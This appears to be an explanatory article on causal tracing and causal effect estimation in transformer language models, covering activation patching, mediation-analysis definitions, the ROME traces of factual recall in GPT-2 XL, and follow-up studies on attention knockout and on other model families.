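# Causal tracing and causal effect estimation in neural networks: from layers and positions to whole trajectories

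## Networks as causal systems: states, interventions and effects

Causal tracing is a method for finding which parts of a neural network's computation produce a given output. A researcher runs the network, overwrites some of its internal values partway through, lets the run continue and measures how much the output changes. Causal effect estimation is the wider task of specifying what quantity this change measures and computing it from a limited number of runs. Both apply to any network whose internal state changes step by step, whether the steps are layers, positions in a text or moments in time. A network viewed this way is called a neural dynamics model. Most published experiments use transformers, the architecture behind current large language models.

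### The grid of hidden states

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. In between, it computes one vector for each token at each layer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced causal tracing, arranges these vectors in a grid, with layers along one axis and token positions along the other. Each cell holds a hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$, the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$. GPT-2 XL, the main model studied in the paper, has 48 layers, so a ten-token prompt fills 480 cells.

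At the edge of the grid, $h_i^{(0)}$ is a vector for the token plus a vector for its position. Every later cell follows one rule:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

- $h_i^{(l-1)}$ is the state that the previous layer left at the same position. It passes through unchanged.
- $a_i^{(l)}$ is the attention term, which brings in information from other positions. An attention layer consists of several heads running in parallel. Each head gives a weight to position $i$ and to every earlier position, and adds up what it extracts from their hidden states in those proportions. Later positions get no weight, since the task is to predict what comes later.
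- $m_i^{(l)}$ is the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position alone. It normalises the sum of the previous state and the attention term, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix.

The prediction comes from a single cell, the last layer at the last position.

Each layer adds its output to the state instead of replacing it, so the vector at a position is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A layer takes its input from the stream by a linear projection, and its output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, which some heads and neurons appear to do.

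Overwriting a hidden state replaces everything that has built up at that position up to that layer, whereas overwriting one attention or MLP term replaces only a single layer's contribution. Overwriting a hidden state does not change any of its contents that attention has already copied to other positions.

### Why the grid is a causal graph

The grid has the form of a structural causal model, the standard mathematical object in research on causation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) defines a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of the others. One variable is a parent of another if changing it alone can change what the other's mechanism returns. In a transformer, the variables are the hidden states and the mechanism is the update rule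 above. The parents of $h_i^{(l)}$ are the states one layer down at positions 1 to $i$. Because parents are always in a lower layer, the graph of these relations has no loops, and each input determines the value of every state.

An intervention changes a mechanism. A hard intervention, written $do(Z=z)$, replaces the mechanism of $Z$ with the constant $z$ and leaves every other mechanism unchanged, so everything downstream of $Z$ responds as it normally would. A soft intervention replaces the mechanism with a different function, such as the old value plus a fixed vector. Both differ from selecting the runs in which $Z$ happened to equal $z$, because in those runs whatever produced $z$ may also have affected the output by another route.

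A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab gives a toy example. A network correctly adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two and stores their sum in a particular hidden state. The network outputs 9 on the input 1, 3, 5 and 15 on the input 4, 5, 6. In the second run, the hidden state should hold 9, the sum of 4 and 5. The experimenter copies that state into the first run. If the hypothesis is right, the first run now adds 9 and 5 and outputs 14. Replacing an activation in one run with its value from another run is called activation patching, and causal tracing applies it across the whole grid of layers and positions.

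Researchers can measure and set the variables inside a neural network exactly, which few sciences allow. Geiger and colleagues contrast networks with weather, brains and economies, where nobody can do this for the small-scale variables. They add that the low-level causal facts about a network are in a sense already known, since the weights and the code determine everything. Researchers still have to find out which of the many variables matter for a given behaviour, and whether a description short enough for a person to follow is faithful to those facts.

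### Total, direct and indirect effects

The vocabulary for effects that pass through intermediate variables comes from epidemiology and statistics. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses the example of a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. Aspirin intake is a mediator, a variable that lies between cause and outcome and transmits part of the effect.

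Let $x$ stand for giving the drug and $x^*$ for withholding it. $Y_x$ is the outcome under the drug, and $Z_x$ is the amount of aspirin a patient takes under the drug. Pearl's definitions are then:

- **Total effect**, $E(Y_x) - E(Y_{x^*})$. Give the drug and let aspirin intake follow as it will.
- **Natural direct effect**, $E(Y_{x,Z_{x^*}}) - E(Y_{x^*})$. Give the drug, but keep each patient's aspirin at the level he or she would have taken without it.
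- **Natural indirect effect**, $E(Y_{x^*,Z_x}) - E(Y_{x^*})$. Withhold the drug, but give each patient the aspirin he or she would have taken with it.

A controlled direct effect, unlike a natural one, is measured with everyone's aspirin fixed at a dose the experimenter chooses. To show that the two can differ, Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. This patient's natural direct effect is zero, because it is defined with aspirin held at the level the patient would take without the drug, which is none. The controlled direct effect at a normal dose of aspirin is positive. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the indirect effect is also zero, even though the drug cures the patient. Direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect in linear systems, but nonlinear systems can also have an interaction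 effect that belongs to neither.

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, had already shown that these quantities are hard to measure in people. The usual remedy, statistical adjustment for the intermediate variable, can give biased answers. Even a randomised crossover trial, in which every patient spends time both on and off the drug, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. This is because the term $Y_{x^*,Z_x}$ describes a patient who is off the drug but takes the aspirin they would take on it, and no arm of the trial contains such a patient. Pearl added a definition that holds in nonlinear systems, conditions under which the effects can still be estimated from data, and an extension to path-specific effects, which travel along a chosen set of connections.

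An experimenter can directly measure the output a network would give on input $x^*$ if $Z$ took the value it has on input $x$. They run the network on $x$ and record $Z$, then run it on $x^*$ and overwrite $Z$ with the recorded value. The weights stay the same throughout, and the first run affects the second only through the recorded value.

### Mediation analysis comes to language models

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) were the first to apply this scheme to language models, in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. Researchers were already intervening on activations by then. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a history and survey of the field, date the first such interventions of the current wave to 2017 and 2018, when researchers began forcing single neurons on or off. Vig and colleagues added a definition of the effect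 they were measuring.

Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2. For the prompt "The nurse said that", the outcome is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". In their worked example, these probabilities are 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. The intervention changes "nurse" to "man", which changes the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. They define effects as proportional changes, so the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

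The mediator can be a single neuron at the position of the profession word. To measure the indirect effect through it, Vig and colleagues kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to its value from the "man" run. To measure the direct effect, they used "man" in the prompt and held the neuron at its "nurse" value. They averaged these effects over 2,873 prompts, built from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. They applied the same method to attention heads, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people.

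The effects were concentrated in a few components. In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 of the 144 attention heads had the same effect as intervening on all of them, and the first six heads picked by a greedy search were in layers 4 and 5. Intervening on about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of intervening on all of them, and more than half of that 4% were in the embeddings and the first hidden layer. The average total effect on the profession prompts was 112 for the trained network but 0.12 for a copy with random weights, so the bias comes from training rather than the architecture.

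This finding may not hold generally. The average of 112 combines about 129 for stereotypically female professions with about 15 for stereotypically male ones. The results were also less clear for masked models, which fill in blanks instead of continuing a text. In BERT, the effects looked concentrated or spread out depending on how the researchers scored continuations of several tokens.

### Why a classifier on hidden states is not enough

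Vig and colleagues proposed their method partly in response to probing, then the usual way to study hidden states. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as the tense of the main verb, from a network's hidden states. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, say this work peaked between 2016 and 2019 and credit it with a rich catalogue of the information present in activations. High accuracy shows that the property can be recovered from the hidden states, but it does not show whether the rest of the network uses it, because probing does not involve the network's own output.

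Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this directly in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe recovered tense from one such encoder with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same encoder trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% for chance. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. In a related experiment with random starting vectors, accuracy for the same type of encoder fell to about 61%.

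States that probes read poorly can also affect a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compared probing and patching in a vision transformer that counts simple shapes. In the final layers, probes read the count from the image patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but patching those states had no effect. In the middle layers, patching the states of the same image patches flipped the model's answer from one to two, even though probes found only a weak signal there. The pattern held across 20 image pairs, though the study used one small network and synthetic images.

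In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analysed a truthfulness probe in the language model Gemma-2-9B using a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions, or features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13% of answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features. When they ranked features on half the data and tested on the other half, the gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. The probe's weights are therefore a poor guide to which features the model uses, though better than chance.

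A model may have used information that a probe can recover but its output lacks. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer, from about fifty candidates, on 73.9% of trials in which the model had answered incorrectly. This doesn't by itself show that the model left the information unused, as a small counterexample in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) illustrates. Let the correct label $Z$ be 0 or 1, and let a model give its two candidates the scores 0 and $Z-2$. The second score is always negative, so the model always picks the first candidate, yet the second score reveals $Z$ exactly. The information affects the scores and is lost only when the model picks the candidate with the highest one.

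Patching can show that a state matters, but not what information it carries. With Huang and Chang's images of three or four objects, patching middle-layer states moved the model's count towards that of the source image, but often not all the way, which suggests that the states held something less precise than a number. Probes remain useful for working out what information a state carries.

### Layers, time steps and actions

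A network's state changes from layer to layer within a single pass. An intervention overwrites a cell at some layer and can change only the layers above it. The computation is deterministic, so one altered run gives the exact effect for that input.

A recurrent network applies the same update at every time step to its previous state and the next input. An intervention overwrites the state after some step. Later updates combine the altered state with new inputs, and may preserve, erase or amplify the change. Token positions in a transformer form a similar sequence, except that attention can read from an early position directly, without passing through the positions in between. In a small version of GPT-2, Vig and colleagues saw a neuron's effect persist at the same index from one layer to the next, and likened this to the way gated recurrent networks carry their state across time steps.

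When a model generates text and actions, the state is the whole history so far: the prompt, the tokens the model has produced and any tool results. An intervention replaces a sentence or an action and lets the model continue from there. The same procedure can be extended to treat an entire agent run as a causal model. Models usually draw each token at random from their predicted probabilities, so two continuations from the same history can differ even without an intervention. The effect of a step is therefore the difference in average outcome between many continuations from the original step and many from its replacement. For an agent, the experimenter must also restore any files, web pages and accounts the agent has altered. Where that is impossible, the experimenter loses the ability to repeat a run exactly, which made networks easier to study than patients.

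## How causal tracing maps a fact across layers and positions

Causal tracing starts from a prompt that a language model completes correctly. The experimenter scrambles the part of the input that names the subject, so that the model no longer gives the correct answer, and then restores one hidden state at a time to see which restorations recover it. Meng and colleagues published their results in 2022, mostly for GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. Each fact they traced has a subject, a relation and an object. In "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle", the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is location in a city, and the object is Seattle.

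In a lecture on the method, Bau (2026), who co-wrote the original paper, compares the intact and scrambled runs to a healthy patient and a sick one. A doctor who suspects that diet explains the difference can put the sick patient on the healthy patient's diet and watch for a recovery. But giving overweight people new library cards won't make them lose weight, even if healthy people tend to carry different ones. Similarly, most changes to a network's internal values have no sensible effect, and a trace is a search for the few that do.

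### Three runs of the same prompt

GPT-2 XL splits "The Space Needle is in downtown" into seven tokens: "The", "Space", "Need", "le", "is", "in" and "downtown". The first four make up the subject. The algorithm then goes as follows:

1. Clean run: run the model on the prompt and save the hidden state in every cell of the grid. Record the probability of the correct next token, "Seattle".
2. Corrupted run: run the model on the same prompt, but add random noise to the embeddings of the four subject tokens before the first layer. Record the probability of "Seattle" again.
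3. Corrupted run with one state restored: add the noise as in step 2, but at one chosen layer and position overwrite the hidden state with the value saved in step 1. Let the rest of the computation proceed normally and record the probability of "Seattle".
4. Repeat step 3 for every layer and position.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh noise and average the results.

Step 2 is a soft intervention on the embeddings, and step 3 adds a hard intervention on one hidden state. Step 3 patches a clean value into a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising.

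The noise added to each number in an embedding comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\nu$. Meng and colleagues set $\nu$ to three times the standard deviation of the model's embeddings and drew ten noise samples per prompt. Their appendix gives $\nu$ as 0.1 for GPT-2 XL, while *Causal Tracing (ROME)* (Arora, 2023), a notebook that reimplements the method, uses about 0.135.

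Arora's notebook performs the runs on the Space Needle prompt with a single noise sample. In the clean run, GPT-2 XL gives "Seattle" a probability of 97.6%, and the runner-up, "Bellev" (the beginning of Bellevue), gets 0.3%. In the corrupted run, "Seattle" falls to 2.6%. The top candidates are "Los" and "San" at a little over 3% each, with Toronto, Chicago and Houston close behind. The model still predicts a city because the noise was not applied to the words "is in downtown". The trace therefore identifies states that distinguish Seattle from other cities. It doesn't reveal what makes the model predict a city at all, because that works in both runs.

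In the restored run for the token "le" at layer 15, the model computes everything up to that layer from the noisy embeddings. The experimenter then replaces the vector at "le" with the clean one and leaves the other six positions unchanged. In the layers above, attention at "is", "in" and "downtown" can read the clean state at "le", alongside the noisy states at "The", "Space" and "Need". If the probability of "Seattle" rises, the state at "le" contained information about the Space Needle that the upper layers could still use.

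The experimenter knows the results for some cells in advance. Restoring the last layer at "downtown" recovers the full clean probability, since the model computes its prediction from that cell alone. Restoring the embedding of "is", "in" or "downtown" has no effect, since the noise didn't change it.

### Total and indirect effects

Let $o$ be the correct object, $P[o]$ its probability in the clean run and $P_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run. Let $P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o]$ be its probability in the corrupted run with the state at position $i$ and layer $l$ restored. The total effect of the corruption and the indirect effect of one state are:

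$$\text{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o]$$

$$\text{IE}(i,l) = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

In Arora's run the total effect is 0.976 − 0.026 = 0.950. Restoring a single state with an indirect effect close to 0.950 would undo almost all of the damage, while restoring one with an effect of zero would make no difference. The effect is negative if restoring the state lowers the probability further.

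The second formula is Pearl's natural indirect effect, where the noisy input corresponds to the withheld drug. Meng and colleagues also considered the direct effect, which bypasses the chosen state, but found it noisy and uninformative, as Vig and colleagues had before them.

To summarise many facts, they averaged both quantities. Prompts differ in length, so the average for a position goes by the token's role, for example the last token of the subject. If $i_n(r)$ is the position of the token with role $r$ in prompt $n$, then over $N$ prompts:

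$$\text{ATE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\text{TE}_n \qquad\qquad \text{AIE}(r,l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\text{IE}_n(i_n(r),\,l)$$

The average indirect effects (AIE) of different cells don't sum to the average total effect (ATE). The state at layer 16 contains everything in the state at layer 15 plus one more layer's output, so restoring either one repairs much of the same information.

A full map of the Space Needle prompt has 48 × 7 = 336 cells, and each needs its own restored run. Arora makes three maps, one for hidden states, one for MLP outputs and one for attention outputs. That comes to 1,008 restored runs for a single noise sample, which by the notebook's estimate should take less than a minute on a standard graphics card with 12 GB of memory. In general, one map of a prompt with $T$ tokens in a model with $L$ layers takes $1 + K(1 + LT)$ forward passes for $K$ noise samples.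 With ten samples, this is 3,371 passes for the Space Needle prompt, and about 3.4 million for a thousand prompts of the same length. The restored runs don't depend on each other, so a computer can process them in batches. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes an approximation that needs less compute. It uses gradients to estimate the effect of every patch from two forward passes and one backward pass.

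### An early site and a late site

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could complete. To find these facts, they had the model continue templates from CounterFact, a dataset they built for the paper, always taking the most probable next token. They kept texts in which the model named the correct object before any other capitalised word, cut each text off just before the object, and drew the 1,000 at random from the resulting prompts.

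On these prompts, the correct token has an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run, and the reported average total effect is 18.6 percentage points. The model is therefore unusually confident on the Space Needle prompt. Even with the subject corrupted, the model keeps, on average, almost a third of its original probability on the correct token.

The table lists the largest effects. The last figure is the average probability after restoration, 16.5%, minus the corrupted baseline.

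| What the experimenter restores | Where | Average indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 points |
| MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers | Last subject token, centred on layer 17 | 6.6 points |
| Attention outputs of ten neighbouring layers | Last subject token | 1.6 points |
| Attention outputs of ten neighbouring layers | Last token of the prompt, centred on layer 32 | about 8.0 points |

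The map of hidden states has two regions with strong effects. The late site is in the last layers at the last token, "downtown" in the example. Meng and colleagues call it unsurprising, since the prediction comes from there. The new discovery was the early site, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, "le" in the example. Restoring just one of the grid's hundreds of vectors there recovers 8.7 of the 18.6 points, or about 47% of the total effect.

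Tokens in GPT-2 XL can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the state at "le" can't depend on the later words "is in downtown". It is the same whether the rest of the prompt is about the Space Needle's city, its height or its architect. The early site must therefore carry some description of the subject, but the map of hidden states can't show whether that description already includes the city.

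The network's structure also explains why the effect rises and then falls with depth. In the lowest layers, the state at "le" holds little more than that token's own embedding, and restoring it leaves the other three subject tokens noisy. The effect can grow once attention has moved information from the rest of the name to this position. In the upper layers, attention has already carried the noisy information to later positions, so restoring the state at "le" comes too late. A peak at layer 15 means that the state is informative by then and that later positions haven't yet made much use of it. It doesn't mean that layer 15 itself computes the answer.

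The averages also hide variation between prompts. When Meng and colleagues picked the best layer at the last subject token separately for each prompt, restoring it raised the average probability to 19.5%, a gain of about 11 percentage points versus 8.7 for a fixed layer. Some of the extra gain is chance, since picking the maximum of many noisy estimates overstates the true maximum.

In some prompts, the last subject token hardly matters. The decisive token is "Windows" in a prompt about the manufacturer of Windows Media Player, "Mitsubishi" in one about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, and "Madame" in one about where Madame de Montesson died. The last case looks more like a guess from a French title than the recall of a fact about a particular woman. In another prompt, the prediction that a musician plays the piano seems to depend mostly on the word "performing", which isn't part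 of the name. Meng and colleagues selected prompts by whether the model got the answer right, which lets lucky guesses into the sample. A trace of such a prompt still correctly shows which states the prediction depends on, but those states have little to do with a stored fact.

### How well the pattern holds up

The last subject token is also the last token with added noise, so its importance might be an artefact of where the corruption ends. To check this, Meng and colleagues also corrupted the token after the subject. The effects became somewhat smaller, which they attributed to the model losing some of its ability to read the relation, but the early site stayed at the last subject token. They also tried noise that matched the mean and covariance of real embeddings, and noise from a uniform distribution. Both reduced the total effect but left it large enough to trace. All of these checks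 use random noise rather than replacing the subject with another real one, and that choice can change the result.

They also compared their causal tracing maps with maps from integrated gradients, which scores each hidden state by how sensitive the output is to it. The gradient maps were scattered and revealed neither the last subject token nor the middle MLP layers, so a researcher using them alone would not have found the early site. Because the two methods measure different things, their disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong.

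Causal tracing gave similar maps for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). Both models have an early site at the last subject token, where MLPs play a large role, and attention dominates at the last token of the prompt. Unlike in GPT-2 XL, attention in the first few layers also had a visible effect at the last subject token. Meng and colleagues suggest that attention weights may play a larger part in storing facts in these models, or that the models may have to gather the subject's name faster because they have fewer layers (28 in GPT-J and 44 in GPT-NeoX, compared with 48 in GPT-2 XL).

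### Separating the MLPs from attention

A hidden state is a running total, so restoring it doesn't reveal which components contributed the useful part. To find out, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of the MLPs and attention layers separately. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer generally had a negligible effect. They attribute this to the decisive information accumulating over several layers. Restoring one layer's output leaves the noisy embedding and the noisy outputs of all the other layers in place.

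They therefore restored ten layers at a time. For layer $l$, they set all the MLP outputs from layer $l-4$ to layer $l+5$ at one position to their clean values, and they did the same for attention. At the last subject token, the MLP window centred on layer 17 had an average effect of 6.6 points, while attention windows reached only 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more. In individual prompts, some window of MLP outputs usually restored most of the original prediction. Choosing the best window for each prompt gave an average probability of 23.6%, compared with 27.0% in the clean run.

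Comparing MLPs with attention is fair in that both windows cover ten layers, but neither result can fairly be compared with the 8.7 points for a hidden state. Overwriting a hidden state also removes the noise that has built up at that position, while restoring a window of outputs only adds clean terms on top of that noise. The window also limits how precisely an effect can be located. The value for layer 17 describes layers 13 to 22 together, and it would look the same whether one of those layers produced most of the effect or all ten shared it. Neighbouring windows have nine layers in common, which makes the map look smooth even if the layers themselves differ sharply.

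### Freezing the later MLPs

The window experiment shows that clean MLP outputs are sufficient to bring back part of the answer. Meng and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether the restored hidden states need the MLPs above them in order to have their effect. It works like this:

1. In the corrupted run, save the output of every MLP at the chosen token, for example "le".
2. Restore the clean hidden state at that token at layer $l$, as in an ordinary trace.
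3. In every layer above $l$, force the MLP at that token to give the output saved in step 1, whatever input it now receives.
4. Record the probability of the correct answer and compare it with the ordinary restored run.

The restored state can still influence the output through attention, including through MLPs at later positions, but it can no longer act through the MLPs at its own token. The experiment thus measures a path-specific effect, the part of the indirect effect that travels along routes avoiding those MLPs:

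$$\text{IE}_{\text{severed}}(i,l) = P_{*,\;\text{clean } h_i^{(l)},\;\text{corrupted } m_i^{(k)} \text{ for all } k>l}\,[o] - P_*[o]$$

When Meng and colleagues froze the later MLPs, the effect of restoring a state disappeared in the lowest layers but hardly changed in the higher ones. They saw no such transition between lower and higher layers when they froze the attention layers in the same way.

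This shows a progression across the layers of the early site that the ordinary map does not. A clean state in a low layer is useful only if the MLPs above it can process it. By a higher layer, the clean state already contains the results of that processing, and attention can pass them on without further MLP computation at that token. Meng and colleagues place this transition at around layer 18 in GPT-2 XL.

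It is unclear what the MLPs turn the state into. They might add "Seattle" to the vector, or a fuller description of the Space Needle from which attention layers later extract the city. Freezing the MLPs would destroy the effect in either case. The frozen outputs also aren't neutral, because the MLPs computed them from a scrambled name. Some of the gap could come from these misleading outputs staying in the sum rather than from the right ones being absent.

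In a follow-up, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) repeated the test on GPT-J. Severing the MLPs again made a large difference in the lower layers, and the difference shrank after layer 8. They concluded that a range of MLPs acts jointly, and chose layers 3 to 8 as the critical range. This reading fits the experiment better than singling out one layer, since freezing all the later MLPs at once can't assign the effect to any one of them.

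### The localised factual association hypothesis

Meng and colleagues used the traces to propose a mechanism for how GPT stores facts. Each MLP in the middle layers takes in a vector encoding a subject and outputs a vector encoding memorised properties of that subject. The outputs of the middle MLPs add up at the subject's last token, and attention in the higher layers then copies the sum to the last token of the prompt. Under this proposal, the fact is located in the MLPs of the middle layers, at the subject's last token. They added that the order of layers within the middle range does not matter, and conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

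The evidence for the position is the most direct. Restoring the state at the last subject token recovers almost half of the total effect on average over 1,000 prompts, and the result holds when the noise extends one token further. There are exceptions to this average, such as "Mitsubishi Electric" and "Windows Media Player". The importance of the MLPs also has good support, because the window and freezing experiments both indicate it. The traces support a broad band of layers around layer 17, but their resolution is too low to identify a narrower range.

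The evidence for the copying step is weaker. Restoring attention outputs at the last token recovers about 8 points, so attention there carries information that the answer depends on. But Meng and colleagues measured this effect and the MLP effects at the subject in separate runs. To show that attention copies the sum of the MLP outputs, an experiment would have to follow the path from the MLPs at the subject to attention at the last token.

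Causal tracing can show that the answer depends on what the middle MLPs compute at the subject's last token, but not that these MLPs *store* the fact. It changes activations, not the weights, and the model may need a computation to recall a fact that is stored elsewhere. For example, the MLPs might identify the subject from its name, while other weights link that subject to Seattle.

The conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable rests even less on the traces. Meng and colleagues based it on a 2021 finding by Zhao and colleagues that swapping the order of layers in a transformer changed its behaviour very little. In the traces, restoring the output of a single MLP has almost no effect, which is compatible with a fact being spread over many layers but doesn't show that one layer could hold it alone.

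The prompts also cover only facts that link a named subject to an object through a simple relation, and Meng and colleagues say that they did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. To test the claim about storage, they tried to insert new facts by editing the weights, rather than the activations, of a single MLP in the middle layers.

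## Tests of the claim that facts sit in the middle layers

Meng and colleagues hypothesized that MLPs in the middle layers recall a subject's properties and that attention copies them to the end of the prompt. Other researchers have since tracked how a fact moves through the model, repeated the causal tracing on newer models, and edited weights to test whether tracing locates where a fact is stored. Their results mostly support the MLPs' role at the subject's tokens, but give less support to the claim that facts are stored there.

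### How the answer reaches the last token

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduces attention knockout, which blocks attention between positions instead of restoring states. Only attention moves information between positions, so blocking attention to the subject in the layers that read it should damage the prediction.

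Before an attention head turns its scores into weights, the model adds a mask $M$ to them, which is normally there to hide later tokens. To stop position $r$ from reading position $c$ in layer $\ell+1$, Geva and colleagues set

$$M_{rc}^{\ell+1,j} = -\infty \quad \text{for every head } j$$

Position $c$ then gets a weight of zero, and the remaining positions share its weight. Information may already have passed between the two positions in an earlier layer, so the researchers blocked nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple".

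Blocking the prompt's last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking it from attending to the other words, which express the relation, cut the probability by 35–45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. So in "Beats Music is owned by", the last token receives information about the relation first and about Beats Music later. Within the subject, the final token mattered most. The prediction usually stayed the same when the end of the prompt could attend to that token but no other part of the name. This experiment adds no noise to the input, so its support for the position of the early site can't be an artefact of how causal tracing corrupts the subject.

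The 60% figure is probably too high. GPT models depend heavily on the first token of a prompt, whatever it is, and the subject often comes first. When Geva and colleagues left the first token readable, the largest drop for the subject was 40%, though the two stages still came in the same order.

Geva and colleagues then looked at what the last subject token holds when attention reads it. They passed its hidden state through the model's output layer, as if it were a final state, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", the state at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL gives "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark", among others. To measure roughly how many of the 50 tokens relate to the subject, they calculated the share that also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about it, leaving out common words. This share rises with depth to almost 50%, compared with 4.1% for the average of the subject's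 token embeddings. The output layer is poorly suited to states from early layers, so part of the rise could come from the measure itself, but they think this is unlikely to explain all of it.

To find where these attributes come from, they zeroed the outputs of ten consecutive MLPs at that token. Removing the early MLPs reduced the share at layer 40 by about 88%, while removing attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. The traces also pointed to MLPs, but this result shows that the early MLPs contribute in addition to the middle ones.

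Finally, they passed each attention layer's output at the last token of the prompt through the output layer and checked whether the top token was the model's answer. In GPT-2 XL, it was in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the attention figure to 30.2%. Giving attention the subject's states from early layers, before the MLPs had added information to them, also lowered it by up to half.

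Attention does more here than copy the answer from the subject's hidden state. The answer ranks about 1,000th on average in that state, out of a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens, but first in the attention output. Some of the knowledge also appears to be in the attention weights. For 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights alone link one of the subject's tokens to the answer, such as "iPod" to "Apple". In GPT-2 XL these heads are mostly in layers 24 to 45, so for some facts the link between subject and answer lies at least partly outside the middle MLPs.

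### Other architectures

GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are old models from one family. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 100 CounterFact prompts for each. They took three measures at the last subject token:

- **Restoration** is the ordinary trace, applied to attention and MLP outputs separately.
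- **Severing** is the original study's freezing test, applied to either the attention or the MLP outputs.
- **Knockout** sets the outputs of five consecutive attention or MLP layers to zero, then counts how many of the model's top 50 tokens are close in meaning to words from Wikipedia text about the subject.

In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, early MLPs had large restoration effects, as in the original traces. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it, early attention layers had larger effects than MLPs. Knockout results were similar, with a substantial drop in these two models when Choe and colleagues removed early attention. The DeepSeek model built on LLaMA behaved like LLaMA, so the pattern seems to come from the base model and persist through DeepSeek's further training.

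Choe and colleagues got a different result when they severed the layers where the traced effect was most concentrated. The table shows how far the effect fell.

| Model | Severing attention | Severing MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

Choe and colleagues prefer the knockout result. They argue that information can take other routes when one attention layer is severed, but not when an MLP is, because an MLP works on a single token. This could explain why the attention figures are low, but not why severing the MLPs removes over 80% of the effect in Qwen. The safer conclusion is that Qwen also depends on its early MLPs, and that early attention has a role in Qwen that it doesn't have in GPT-2 XL.

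It isn't clear what that role is. Attention might be collecting the pieces of a name for the MLPs to process, but the pattern remained when Choe and colleagues used single-token subjects, which have no pieces to collect. MLP size, number of heads, attention type and vocabulary didn't explain it either. The pattern also has exceptions within model families. GPT-2 Large shows strong early attention effects, and in LLaMA-3.2-3B early attention appears important under knockout but not under restoration.

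Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found a milder version of the Qwen result in Qwen2.5-7B, where early attention made a secondary contribution and the early-to-middle MLPs remained the main site. They also ran a harder test of whether the effect occurs at the last subject token, using masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks over several passes and let each token attend to the whole text. In GPT, the last subject token is the only part of the name that can attend to all of it. In a diffusion model every subject token can, so the effect could have moved to any of them.

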